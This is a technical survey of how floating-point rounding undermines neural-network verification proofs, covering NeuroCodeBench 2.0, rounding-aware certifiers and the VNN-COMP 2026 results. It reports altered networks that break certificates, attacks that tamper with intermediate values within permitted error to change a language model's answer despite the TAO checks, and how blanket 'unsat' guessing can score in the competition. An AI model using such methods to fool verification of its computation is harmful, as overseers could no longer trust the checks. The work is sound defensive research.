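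TensorFlow chooses the algorithm for each convolutional layer by timing the candidates on random data just before the first input. It times each candidate only once, so other activity on the machine can change which one it picks. In 33 runs of one model on the same input, an Nvidia P100 card used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. PyTorch and Keras let developers fix the choice, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX files, does not.

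#### Fused layers and library functions

Software may also merge layers to save time. For example, batch normalisation multiplies each of a convolution's outputs by a constant and adds another. The software can build these constants into the convolution's weights in advance. This doesn't change the function in real arithmetic, but it changes which numbers are rounded.

Functions such as the exponential also vary, because compilers use different approximations with slightly different rounding. The formula can differ too, since many softmax implementations subtract the same number from every score to avoid very large exponentials, which leaves the result unchanged in exact arithmetic. Without this step, a score of 100 is too large, because e¹⁰⁰ exceeds the largest single-precision number.

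Some software doesn't follow the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces single-precision numbers smaller in magnitude than 2⁻¹²⁶ with 0 and has no supported way to prevent this. The error is tiny, but a proof that assumes standard arithmetic doesn't cover it, so he ran his experiments without TensorFlow.

#### Conversion to ONNX

Conversion can change a network before it runs. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) compared converted models with their originals and counted every output difference above 10⁻⁷. A large fraction of the artificially generated models differed, mostly after conversion from TensorFlow. However, single-precision numbers just above 1 are already about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so this threshold cannot distinguish faulty conversions from ordinary rounding.

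Even a perfect conversion would not close the gap, because ONNX files leave the order of operations open.

### What this means for ordinary networks

A claim that a verifier is sound covers every network, so one purpose-built network is enough to refute it. That network doesn't show how often guarantees fail for ordinary networks, but the available measurements suggest that they rarely do.

In the experiments by Schlögl and colleagues, natural images seldom received different labels on different platforms, but a search can find images that do. One picture is labelled "shirt" on the two Intel processors, with a confidence of 0.50000011, and "coat" on the AMD processor. The differences between platforms are so small that they change the label only when the score is this close to the boundary. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that no order of summation could change the label once an input was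 far enough from the boundary.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite accuracy differences of 2.9% and 6% between platforms, but neither figure measures how much a fixed, verified network changes when it moves to another machine. The 2.9% comes from repeating the training, which produces a different network each time, and the 6% includes the effects of camera noise and image processing.

In tests of single convolutions, Schlögl and colleagues counted how many leading binary digits of the fraction matched between two platforms. With 10⁸ multiplications, the count fell to 0 for at least one value. Nearly equal numbers can also have a count of 0. For example, 1.4999999 and 1.5 differ in the first binary digit after the point. The result therefore doesn't establish a difference of at least a factor of two, which is how Schlögl and colleagues interpret it.

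Ordinary networks still call for caution. Shanmugavelu and colleagues report that standard tests on graph neural networks may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6% when they ignore such machine-level details. Cordeiro and colleagues note that, for some VNN-COMP benchmarks, counterexamples from verifiers that assume real arithmetic may not hold when the network runs in floating point. The mismatch can produce false alarms as well as false proofs.

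The risk is much greater when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive. Such a person can alter a network with little effect on its ordinary performance. Murray's altered MNIST classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. Of the 9,549 test images certified as robust, he found 24 for which a nearby image received a different label. He also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, because his search could miss counterexamples.

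A safety margin well above the measured differences between platforms is probably enough for most purposes when a company has trained the network itself. But measurements on ordinary inputs give little protection when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, so the proof has to cover the deployment environment.

### Covering every order

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness. One reason is the number of orders in which a neuron's terms can be added. Three terms can be added two at a time in three ways, ten terms in 34,459,425 ways, and the 784 terms of a neuron that receives a small greyscale image in more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways. A verifier that checked each order separately would have to check every combination of orders across all the neurons in the network.

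Rounding also removes the structure that makes exact verification manageable. Even when the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the deployed network is not linear, because each rounded operation turns a straight line into tiny steps. A complete verifier for the deployed network would have to account for these steps as well as the ReLU states.

The alternative is to prove one error bound that holds for every order. Murray uses a standard result for a sum of n products w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero,

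|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for single precision and 2⁻⁵³ for double precision. The inequality holds for any order of addition, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only a sequential one.

The example with 2⁵³, 1 and 1 has two additions and no multiplications, so a similar bound limits the error to at most ((1 + 2⁻⁵³)² − 1) × (2⁵³ + 2), which is just over 2. The resulting interval extends from slightly below 2⁵³ to slightly above 2⁵³ + 4 and contains the results of both orders of addition.

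This bound is quick to compute, but it assumes that all rounding errors are in the same direction, and it grows with the length of the sum. For 784 products in single precision, it is about 0.00005 times the sum of their magnitudes. For 3,072 products, the number of inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it is about 3.5 times the sum of their magnitudes in half precision, which is too large to be useful.

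The errors also accumulate from layer to layer. Murray tested this on networks with five hidden layers for a physics data set. Allowing for rounding in single precision reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per layer and by 5.93 points with 1,024. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%.

He recovered part of this loss by also running each test input in double precision and measuring how far the single-precision values differed. This raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95% and limited the loss on the physics networks to 1.4 points. The certificate still covers any order of addition, because the measurements only improve the estimate of the exact values at the test input, and the bound for the surrounding inputs still allows for every order.

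Even so, the inequality doesn't cover every environment, although it holds for any order of addition. It doesn't apply to Winograd's method, which computes different products instead of adding the same ones in a different order. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific code and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

Developers can also reduce the problem by restricting the environment. TensorFlow has a setting that selects the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. But results can still differ between graphics cards, because different cards support different algorithms. *TAO* (2025) describes two other approaches. Tools such as FPRev determine the order in which a system adds numbers, while libraries of reproducible operations remove the variation but are considerably slower and require considerable engineering work.

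With integer arithmetic, a network's output does not depend on the order of operations as long as no result exceeds the format's range, but developers first have to convert the network to integers. If they keep it in floating point and specify exactly which operations it runs, a verifier can compute intervals by following those operations. These intervals are practically sound but loose. A tighter proof has to reason about the rounded operations themselves, so the verifier needs the network's code.

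## NeuroCodeBench 2.0: verifying the network's code

A C program specifies much of what an ONNX file leaves open, including the number format of every variable and the order in which its loops add the terms of each sum. Software verifiers, which engineers already use to find bugs in industrial code, can analyse such a program directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of neural network code. Most runs ended without a verdict, and about 3% gave a wrong one.

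### An activation function that goes down

SoftSign is the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of an S-shaped function that takes more computation. It never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in single precision. In an example from Manino and colleagues, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but the computer returns 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

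The error comes from rounding in the denominator. Near 15, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart, and the larger input is three of these steps above 15. Above 16, the spacing doubles. Adding 1 to the larger input should give 16 plus three of the original steps, but that is halfway between two single-precision numbers, and the computer rounds it to 16 plus four. The quotient falls because the denominator, which grows by four steps from 16, increases by a larger proportion than the numerator, which grows by three steps from 15.

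SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers, so extra precision in the verifier would not reveal the failure. The drop is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Whether such errors matter depends on how the later layers transform them, which is a reason to verify the code of the whole network.

### From C code to bits

Each problem in the benchmark is a C program that gives its inputs arbitrary values, restricts them to a given set, runs the computation and checks the result. The SoftSign program takes any two finite numbers x₁ and x₂ with x₂ ≥ x₁ and asserts that SoftSign(x₂) ≥ SoftSign(x₁). The verdict is "unsafe" (sat) if some input breaks the assertion and "safe" (unsat) if none does.

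Bounded model checkers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, unroll the program's loops into a list of assignments. A single-precision number has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The tool can therefore describe an addition or multiplication, including its rounding, with a logical formula that links the bits of the result to those of the operands. A solver then looks for bit values that satisfy all the formulas but violate the assertion. For SoftSign, the bits of 15 and 15.00000286 are a solution.

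Modelling the arithmetic at the level of bits treats rounding exactly, but it takes a lot of computation. A real-number verifier describes a neuron's weighted sum with one linear equation. With bits, a single multiplication can need thousands of logical constraints, and the linear structure is lost.

The proof also depends on how the program is compiled and run. According to Manino and colleagues, the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of even the four basic arithmetic operations to the implementation. The proof therefore has to assume that the compiler and processor follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and keep the operations in the program's order. It also needs the right definitions of functions such as the exponential, because these definitions differ between mathematical libraries. The benchmark's network programs come from onnx2c and keras2c, which translate networks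 into C for microcontrollers. A proof about such a program does not apply to the same network running in PyTorch on a graphics card.

### 912 problems with known answers

The problems range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. For mathematical and activation functions, Manino and colleagues established the answer by checking every possible single-precision input. They did the same over a limited range for networks that approximate a polynomial. Other networks have a known answer by design. Some of these encode logic puzzles, using a construction like that of Katz and colleagues but with its gap repaired.

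The remaining 331 problems come from VNN-COMP, and their answers are less certain. Manino and colleagues ran the known counterexamples for 208 properties on the new C code and dropped two properties because none of their counterexamples worked. For the 125 properties without a counterexample, they had to trust the real-number verifiers. More than a quarter of the benchmark's "safe" labels therefore assume that real-number results hold for the C code, an assumption the benchmark is meant to avoid. This has little effect on the results because seven of the eight tools gave no verdict on any VNN-COMP problem.

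An earlier version of the benchmark also had mistakes in two problems about a lunar lander. The exponents were missing from the input bounds, so no input could satisfy the bounds. Every property holds for an empty set of inputs, so both problems were safe, but one was labelled "unsafe".

### Few verdicts, and many false alarms

Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem. The tools were the versions from SV-COMP 2024, the annual competition for software verifiers.

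| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |

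Of the 7,296 runs, 11% gave a correct verdict, 3% a wrong one and 86% none. The share of wrong verdicts looks low because most runs gave no verdict; when a tool did give one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Most of these errors were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't certify a faulty network. Ten of PeSCo's 34 "safe" verdicts were false proofs, all on networks that encode logic puzzles. No other tool gave a false proof.

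Mathematical functions caused many of the false alarms. CBMC lets most of them return any number, or any number in a plausible range. If exp(−x) could be −0.5, for example, the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) would appear to reach 2, although its true values lie between 0 and 1. But CBMC also raised false alarms on networks that use only ReLU. When Manino and colleagues ran those supposed counterexamples, the outputs satisfied the property. They did not look for the bug that caused these false alarms. Pinaka prints no counterexamples, so they could not check its alarms in the same way.

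Among the inconclusive runs, 2,704 timed out and 1,059 ran out of memory. In many others, the tool stopped within seconds because it did not support something in the program. 2LS has an explicit list of mathematical functions that it does not analyse, and CPAChecker stopped at some programs because they used memset, a standard C function for filling memory. Nearly all the wrong verdicts also came in the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread over the whole 15 minutes.

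An obvious remedy is to give the tools the source code of the mathematical functions, which removes one cause of error. With the code of the MUSL library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. Total wrong verdicts fell from 225 to 95. However, PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27. The extra code also gives the tools more to analyse, and 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer no longer gave a verdict on any problem.

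Size is the other obstacle. The tools answered correctly in 42% of runs on single layers, but in fewer than 10% of runs on each kind of complete network. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong verdicts, solved all the logic-puzzle networks with five variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones.

Benchmarks with known answers have also revealed errors in ESBMC, which all five of the researchers help to develop. They left it unchanged for the main tests and also ran its older versions on the benchmark. The 2023 version gave 210 false proofs and 85 false alarms. Many of the false proofs came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. Nobody had noticed the fault until the first NeuroCodeBench exposed it. The 2024 version made no errors and solved 162 problems. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten false proofs,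 and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

### Adding a rounding margin to a Lipschitz bound

A proof can also account for rounding without modelling every bit, as Murray does by extending Lipschitz-based certification. Let m(x) be the margin by which the predicted label's score exceeds another label's score, and let L be a bound on how fast this margin can change with the input. In exact arithmetic, the label cannot change within a distance ε of x if m(x) > Lε for every other label.

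This argument fails for the rounded network, because its output moves in steps. As with SoftSign, it can jump between two neighbouring inputs, however close they are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and bounds the distance between the exact and the rounded margins. The new condition is

computed margin at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error of the margin at x itself, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, which can cost E₁. It then moves to another input x′, which can cost Lε, and returns from the exact margin at x′ to the computed one, which can cost E₂. Suppose the computed margin is 0.50 and Lε is 0.40. If the rounding errors are at most 0.03 and 0.04, a margin of 0.03 remains and the certificate is valid.

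The certifier finds E₁ and E₂ by working through the network layer by layer. If the values entering a layer have an error of at most D, the values leaving it have an error of at most αD + β. Here α is the most the layer can magnify an existing error, and β is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the size of the values it receives. The certifier also checks that no intermediate result can exceed the format's range.

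The rounding allowance grows with the size of the input, and the Lipschitz allowance grows with ε. This explains why the CIFAR-10 classifier lost so many certificates in Murray's tests. Its inputs were about 207 times as large as the radius, and its rounding allowance was on average slightly larger than its Lipschitz allowance. A handwritten-character classifier with the same hidden layers had inputs only 35 times as large as its radius. Its rounding allowance was 8% of its Lipschitz allowance, and it lost about one certificate per hundred images.

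The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found in earlier searches. It certified nothing at the usual radii on the networks he had altered to magnify rounding. The proof checker Rocq has confirmed the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

The guarantee holds for any order of addition. It assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest representable number and that the activation function does not round, which is true of ReLU but not of the sigmoid. An extension covers hardware that replaces very small numbers with 0. The guarantee does not cover fused operations or Winograd's method.

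### Rounding inside a mixed-integer program

FMIPVerify adds rounding to the kind of mixed-integer program that MIPVerify uses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, enclose the floating-point results in intervals of real numbers and then encode the resulting network exactly. In MIPVerify, a neuron's input satisfies an equation such as z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To allow for a rounding error of up to e, an encoding can replace the equation with two inequalities:

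w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b − e ≤ z ≤ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b + e.

If the program has no solution, no rounding errors within these limits can produce a counterexample, so the property holds for the network as it runs. If it has a solution, that solution may combine rounding errors that never occur together, and someone has to run the network to find out. The method can therefore be sound but incomplete for the rounded network.

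The value of e must account for the number format and the order of addition on the deployed machine. Covering every order widens the intervals and makes the proof harder. The solver's own rounding remains a separate problem, as it does for MIPVerify.

### Error bounds for each operation

*TAO* (2026) addresses a different problem. It describes a system for checking whether a remote provider really ran the model a customer paid for. The customer can't just repeat the computation and compare the results, because different graphics cards give slightly different outputs. The system therefore allows each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, a certain rounding error. If the customer disputes the result, both sides compare intermediate values until they narrow the disagreement to one operation, and only that operation needs a final check.

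The system can calculate the permitted error from a worst-case bound or a probabilistic one. For a sum of 1,000 terms, the worst-case bound is about 1,000u times the sum of their magnitudes, where u is the format's rounding unit. The probabilistic bound treats the rounding errors as random, so that many of them cancel. It replaces 1,000u with about 126u and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. The system also uses measured thresholds. To set them, its developers compared four types of Nvidia card on 50 inputs per model and multiplied the largest differences by three. For two language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

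The developers then tried to cheat by changing the intermediate values, within the permitted errors, until the model gave a different answer. With the worst-case bounds, this worked in up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large, an older language model, and up to 12.6% on Qwen3-8B. The probabilistic bounds reduced these figures to 0% for BERT-large and 2.4% for Qwen3-8B, and the measured thresholds reduced both to 0%.

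These attacks also matter for verification, because a sound proof that allowed every operation its worst-case error would have to reject the inputs on which the attacks succeeded, even if nobody changed those inputs. For large models, worst-case bounds on separate operations are too loose to combine into a useful proof, and the system does not combine them. It checks one result for one input, and the check does not cover neighbouring inputs.

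The theoretical bounds allow any order of addition but assume IEEE 754 rounding and the manufacturer's stated accuracy for functions such as the exponential. The measured thresholds also assume that other cards and inputs behave like those tested. In the experiments, the developers switched off the cards' faster but less accurate modes.

### Networks that calculate in whole numbers

Developers can avoid floating-point arithmetic by storing each value as a whole number of small units. With a unit of 1/16, for example, 1.5 becomes 24 and 0.3125 becomes 5. Their product is 120, now in units of 1/256. To return to sixteenths, the processor can divide by 16 and drop the remainder, which gives 7, or 0.4375. The exact product is 0.46875, so this fixed-point arithmetic also rounds, and more coarsely than single precision.

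The advantage is that an integer program can describe the rounding exactly. If p is the product before the division, the result is the only whole number q for which 16q ≤ p ≤ 16q + 15. The program needs no interval, and every solution corresponds to something the network actually does. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, bases its encoding on this bit-precise behaviour. For most of the paper's benchmarks, the encoding solved significantly more problems than solvers that reason about the bits directly, and it took about a tenth of the time where both succeeded.

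*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* applies integer linear programming to networks that PyTorch has converted to integers. The basic method is sound and complete. Gradient-based search and bound propagation, which take little compute and are also used in α,β-CROWN, make it faster. Small integer weights alone do not make the problem easy.

In the extreme case, a binarised network, all weights and neuron outputs are +1 or −1. Researchers have tightened the integer programs used to verify these networks by finding the best convex relaxation of a single neuron, and later of two neurons in the same layer. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) presents a method that works forwards from the first layer and is good at proving robustness. It also discusses an earlier layer-by-layer method, which can find counterexamples but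 cannot prove that none exist.

Integer proofs need fewer assumptions about the machine, but still some. They must drop or round remainders as the hardware does. The order of addition can also matter if a sum exceeds the format's range. Suppose the largest value is 127 and the processor replaces anything larger with 127. Then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. A proof has to rule out such overflows or follow the processor's order.

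Verifying the network's code also requires assuming that the stored weights stay the same. If a fault or an attacker flips the first bit of an 8-bit weight, 5 can become −123. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, which includes such changes in the proof. It first computes a range that contains every output the network could produce after the possible flips. If this range is too wide to prove the property, BFAVerifier translates the problem into a mixed-integer program.

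### What each guarantee costs

The methods differ most in what they promise and in the size of the networks they can handle:

| Method | Guarantee | Networks in the tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software verifier | All inputs in the set, for one C program | Up to 170,000 parameters, most of them unsolved | Up to 15 minutes per problem |
| Lipschitz bound with rounding margin | All inputs within a radius, for any order of addition | Up to about 4.2 million weights | 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a few seconds to three minutes of preparation |
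| Mixed-integer program with rounding intervals | All inputs in the set, for any rounding within the intervals | Classifiers for images of 7 × 7 pixels | A mixed-integer search for each question |
| Error bounds for each operation | One result for one input | Up to 8 billion parameters | 0.3% more running time; a dispute takes 0.4 to 1.2 times the computation of one run |
| Integer program for an integer network | All inputs in the set, with exact arithmetic | Image networks converted by PyTorch, among others | An integer search for each question |

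An integer network seems best for a small controller whose developers can choose the number format, because the proof then describes the arithmetic exactly. The Lipschitz method is the most practical of these methods for a larger floating-point classifier, if its developers train it for such certificates, as with the networks in Murray's tests.

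## VNN-COMP: finding wrong answers by comparing verifiers

Manino and colleagues could count wrong verdicts because they knew most of the correct ones, but nobody knows the correct verdicts for most networks that people want to verify. VNN-COMP therefore gives many verifiers the same questions and uses the counterexamples that some find to check the proofs of the others. The competition had seven entrants in 2023 and 13 in 2026, when the organisers ran them on 3,618 questions about 553 networks.

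### Who has to prove what

Research groups propose the benchmarks, and many of them also enter tools. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers generally don't know the right verdict, so they put the burden of proof on the tool that answers sat. Suppose tool A answers unsat and tool B answers sat:

- If B's counterexample passes the organisers' check, B gets 10 points and A loses 150.
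- If it fails the check, or B submits none, B loses 150 points and A gets 10.

If both tools answer unsat and no other tool has a counterexample, both get 10 points and the organisers check nothing.

The check uses only the input that the tool submits. Tools are also supposed to submit the network's output, but Ladner and colleagues report that this output was sometimes missing or differed from what the organisers computed. They therefore ignore it and run the network themselves.

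The penalty, which the organisers raised after 2022, is meant to deter guessing. If a guess earns 10 points with probability p and loses 150 otherwise, the expected gain is 10p − 150(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%.

The final ranking limits how much penalties can hurt a tool. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, the others score in proportion to their points, and a negative total counts as 0. One of the 2026 benchmarks, SafeNLP, has 1,080 questions about small networks that classify sentences. A new tool called Agate ended it with −97,530 points and scored 0, the same as a tool that hadn't entered. Penalties can still change the order. NeuralSAT had 86 incorrect results on SafeNLP and also scored 0. If it had answered "unknown" to those 86 questions, it would have scored 89.2 and finished third overall instead of fourth.

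### Proofs that no rival can refute

VNN-COMP counts an unsat verdict as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. For a tool that guesses "unsat", p is therefore the probability that no other tool finds a counterexample within the time limit. This probability can be close to 1 even if many of the properties are false.

In 2023, Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. The tool descriptions in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) show that only one other tool, α,β-CROWN, entered this benchmark. Its developers later discovered that Marabou was unsound there.

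Marabou computed bounds in much the same way as CROWN, then passed the problem to Gurobi, as MIPVerify does. Gurobi could report a problem as infeasible when a counterexample should have existed, which would lead to a false proof. The transformers' attention layers also made these problems harder than MIPVerify's. The Marabou team was still working on the fault when Brix and colleagues published their report, which describes it in a footnote and lists Marabou second overall.

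The benchmark's design had made cross-checking almost useless. Its developers, the α,β-CROWN team, had attacked each candidate image by gradient descent, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and removed nearly every image for which the attack found a counterexample. They also removed images that a method like CROWN could easily prove robust. This left 200 questions where robustness was hard to prove and even harder to disprove. In their description for the 2026 competition, the developers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

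The organisers used the vision transformer benchmark again in 2026, and again one tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported every property as proved. It returned 200 unsat verdicts, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 61.5. A program that answered "unsat" every time without reading the network would have scored the same as ACT. ACT's proofs may be correct, but its results on other benchmarks give reason for doubt. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On SAT ReLU, a set of logic puzzles encoded as networks, ACT proved only one of the 50 true properties.

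ACT checks its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs and confirming that the resulting values lie within them. A value outside the bounds would reveal an error even if no other verifier had found a counterexample. But a faulty bound can still contain all the sampled values.

No tool found a valid counterexample in three other main-track benchmarks either. Together with the vision transformers, they make up 484 of the track's 3,373 questions, or 14%. The organisers could not catch a false proof on any of them. By contrast, the α,β-CROWN team kept some questions with counterexamples in its CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the total, to expose unsound tools.

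Even a question with a counterexample may not test a tool's proofs, because a fault in the proof code has no effect if the tool's initial search finds the counterexample. Tsao and Talbot, for example, found α,β-CROWN's false proofs with that search switched off. SoundnessBench, which became part of the competition's main track, therefore contains planted counterexamples that such searches tend to miss.

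### When opposite answers both count

Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance, because the tools and the program that checks the counterexamples round differently. But a tolerance on the input can allow a counterexample to a property that holds. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 1.00005 − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the property is f(x) > 0. The lowest value is f(1) = 0.00005, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, for which f(x) = −0.00005. The organisers would then have had to accept both a correct proof of the property and a counterexample to it.

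Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor, and compare the output with the question:

- If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the sat verdict is correct and every tool that answered unsat loses 150 points.
- If it misses them by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool gets full points, but those that answered unsat keep theirs.
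- If it misses them by more, the sat verdict is incorrect.

In the example, a tool that submits x = 1.0001 now loses 150 points. But x = 1 is a permitted input, and its output, 0.00005, is above the counterexample limit of 0 by less than 10⁻⁴. A tool that submits x = 1 therefore gets full points, and so does a tool that proves the property. The new rule prevents an approximate counterexample from overturning a correct proof, but two tools that give opposite answers can still both earn points.

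This appears to have happened in 2026, on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 questions. α,β-CROWN received credit on every question, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so each must have reported a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN had proved. Yet no tool lost points. Under the rules, this can happen only if the extra counterexample was within the tolerance but not exact. The totals aren't enough to determine whether the property is true.

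ONNX Runtime also rounds, which causes other difficulties at the boundary. If f(x) is never below 10⁻⁹, a verifier that proves f(x) > 0 is right about the exact network. But if ONNX Runtime computes 0 for some permitted input, a rival can submit that input, and the verifier loses 150 points for a correct proof. Using the same software doesn't guarantee the same result either. The organisers run the check on the type of machine each team chose, and in 2026 the teams used two types. Because outputs can differ slightly between processors, a borderline counterexample might pass on one machine and fail on the other.

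Requiring exact inputs also means a tool can now lose points even when it has found a real fault in the network. Searches for counterexamples often end at the edge of the permitted range. If the upper limit is 0.1, a tool may submit the nearest single-precision number, about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too high.

### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, and answered 94% of the questions correctly. The table gives each tool's score, the number of sat and unsat verdicts for which it received credit, and its incorrect results:

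| Place | Tool | Score | Sat | Unsat | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
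| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Verifiers have become much faster, as their results on the ACAS Xu networks show. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 questions, including the five on which Reluplex timed out in 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

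The last column adds up to 1,135 incorrect results, which include both false proofs and sat verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Such a sat verdict may still be right.

Agate accounts for 84% of the total. Its developer, David Shriver, explains that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this explanation, since Agate received credit for no counterexamples, and on SafeNLP it had 661 incorrect results while other tools found counterexamples for 662 questions. Most of its sat verdicts were therefore probably right. But the bug may not explain every error. On a benchmark about database and video-streaming software, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, yet Agate had one incorrect result. No valid counterexample existed to refute an unsat verdict, so Agate must have answered sat.

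By the same reasoning, α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result must have been a counterexample that the organisers rejected, not a proof that was refuted. It was on a SoundnessBench question for which no tool had a valid counterexample. Three of ACT's ten errors were also false alarms, because they were on ACAS Xu properties that other tools proved.

This leaves 176 errors, which could be of either kind. The published table marks an error with a cross and doesn't record which verdict the tool gave. There are some clues:

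- **NeuralSAT (94) and nnenum (58).** SafeNLP accounts for 140 of these 152 errors. Such a concentration could come from inputs that rounding had pushed just outside the permitted range. NeuralSAT's entry also has the same version number as in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, so its code was apparently older than the stricter check. But a fault in the tools' proofs could also show up mainly on one benchmark.
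- **SuperSimple (14) and CORA (1).** All of these were on SAT ReLU, where a counterexample must have every input at exactly 0 or 1. A gradient search can easily stop a little short of that, which would make the counterexample invalid.
- **ACT (7).** These were on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, with 64 true properties and eight false ones. ACT proved all the true ones, so its errors were on seven of the eight false ones. It may have reported false proofs or submitted bad counterexamples.
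- **SobolBox (2).** These are probably false proofs, because SobolBox doesn't compute sound bounds.

The organisers have published the tools' result files, so anyone can look up the verdicts. Until someone does, NeuralSAT's 94 errors are not evidence of 94 false proofs, and α,β-CROWN's single error is weak evidence about whether its 1,982 unsat verdicts are sound.

### Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI

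Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI what you want. It combines several established methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes like those of α-CROWN. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that its developers call "maybe new". Bak and members of several other teams are among the competition's organisers.

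In its first competition, Vibecheck came within 66 points of α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, and far ahead of nnenum, an older tool from the same university that finished 11th. These results are strong evidence that an AI directed by experts can now write a fast and capable verifier.

The evidence for Vibecheck's soundness is weaker. It had no incorrect results, so all 1,161 of its counterexamples in the main track passed the organisers' check, within the tolerance. For its 1,947 proofs, having no incorrect results means only that no other tool produced an exact counterexample to any of them.

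That test was less demanding than it looks from the number of proofs. A false proof can be detected only on a question that has a counterexample, and Vibecheck usually found the counterexample itself. Comparing its totals with α,β-CROWN's on each benchmark shows at least 22 questions where α,β-CROWN found a counterexample and Vibecheck did not. Vibecheck could have reported a false proof on these, but it gave no verdict on any of them. This is encouraging, but 22 is a small number, and a tool with a one-in-ten chance of a false proof on each such question would still make no errors on all 22 about 10% of the time.

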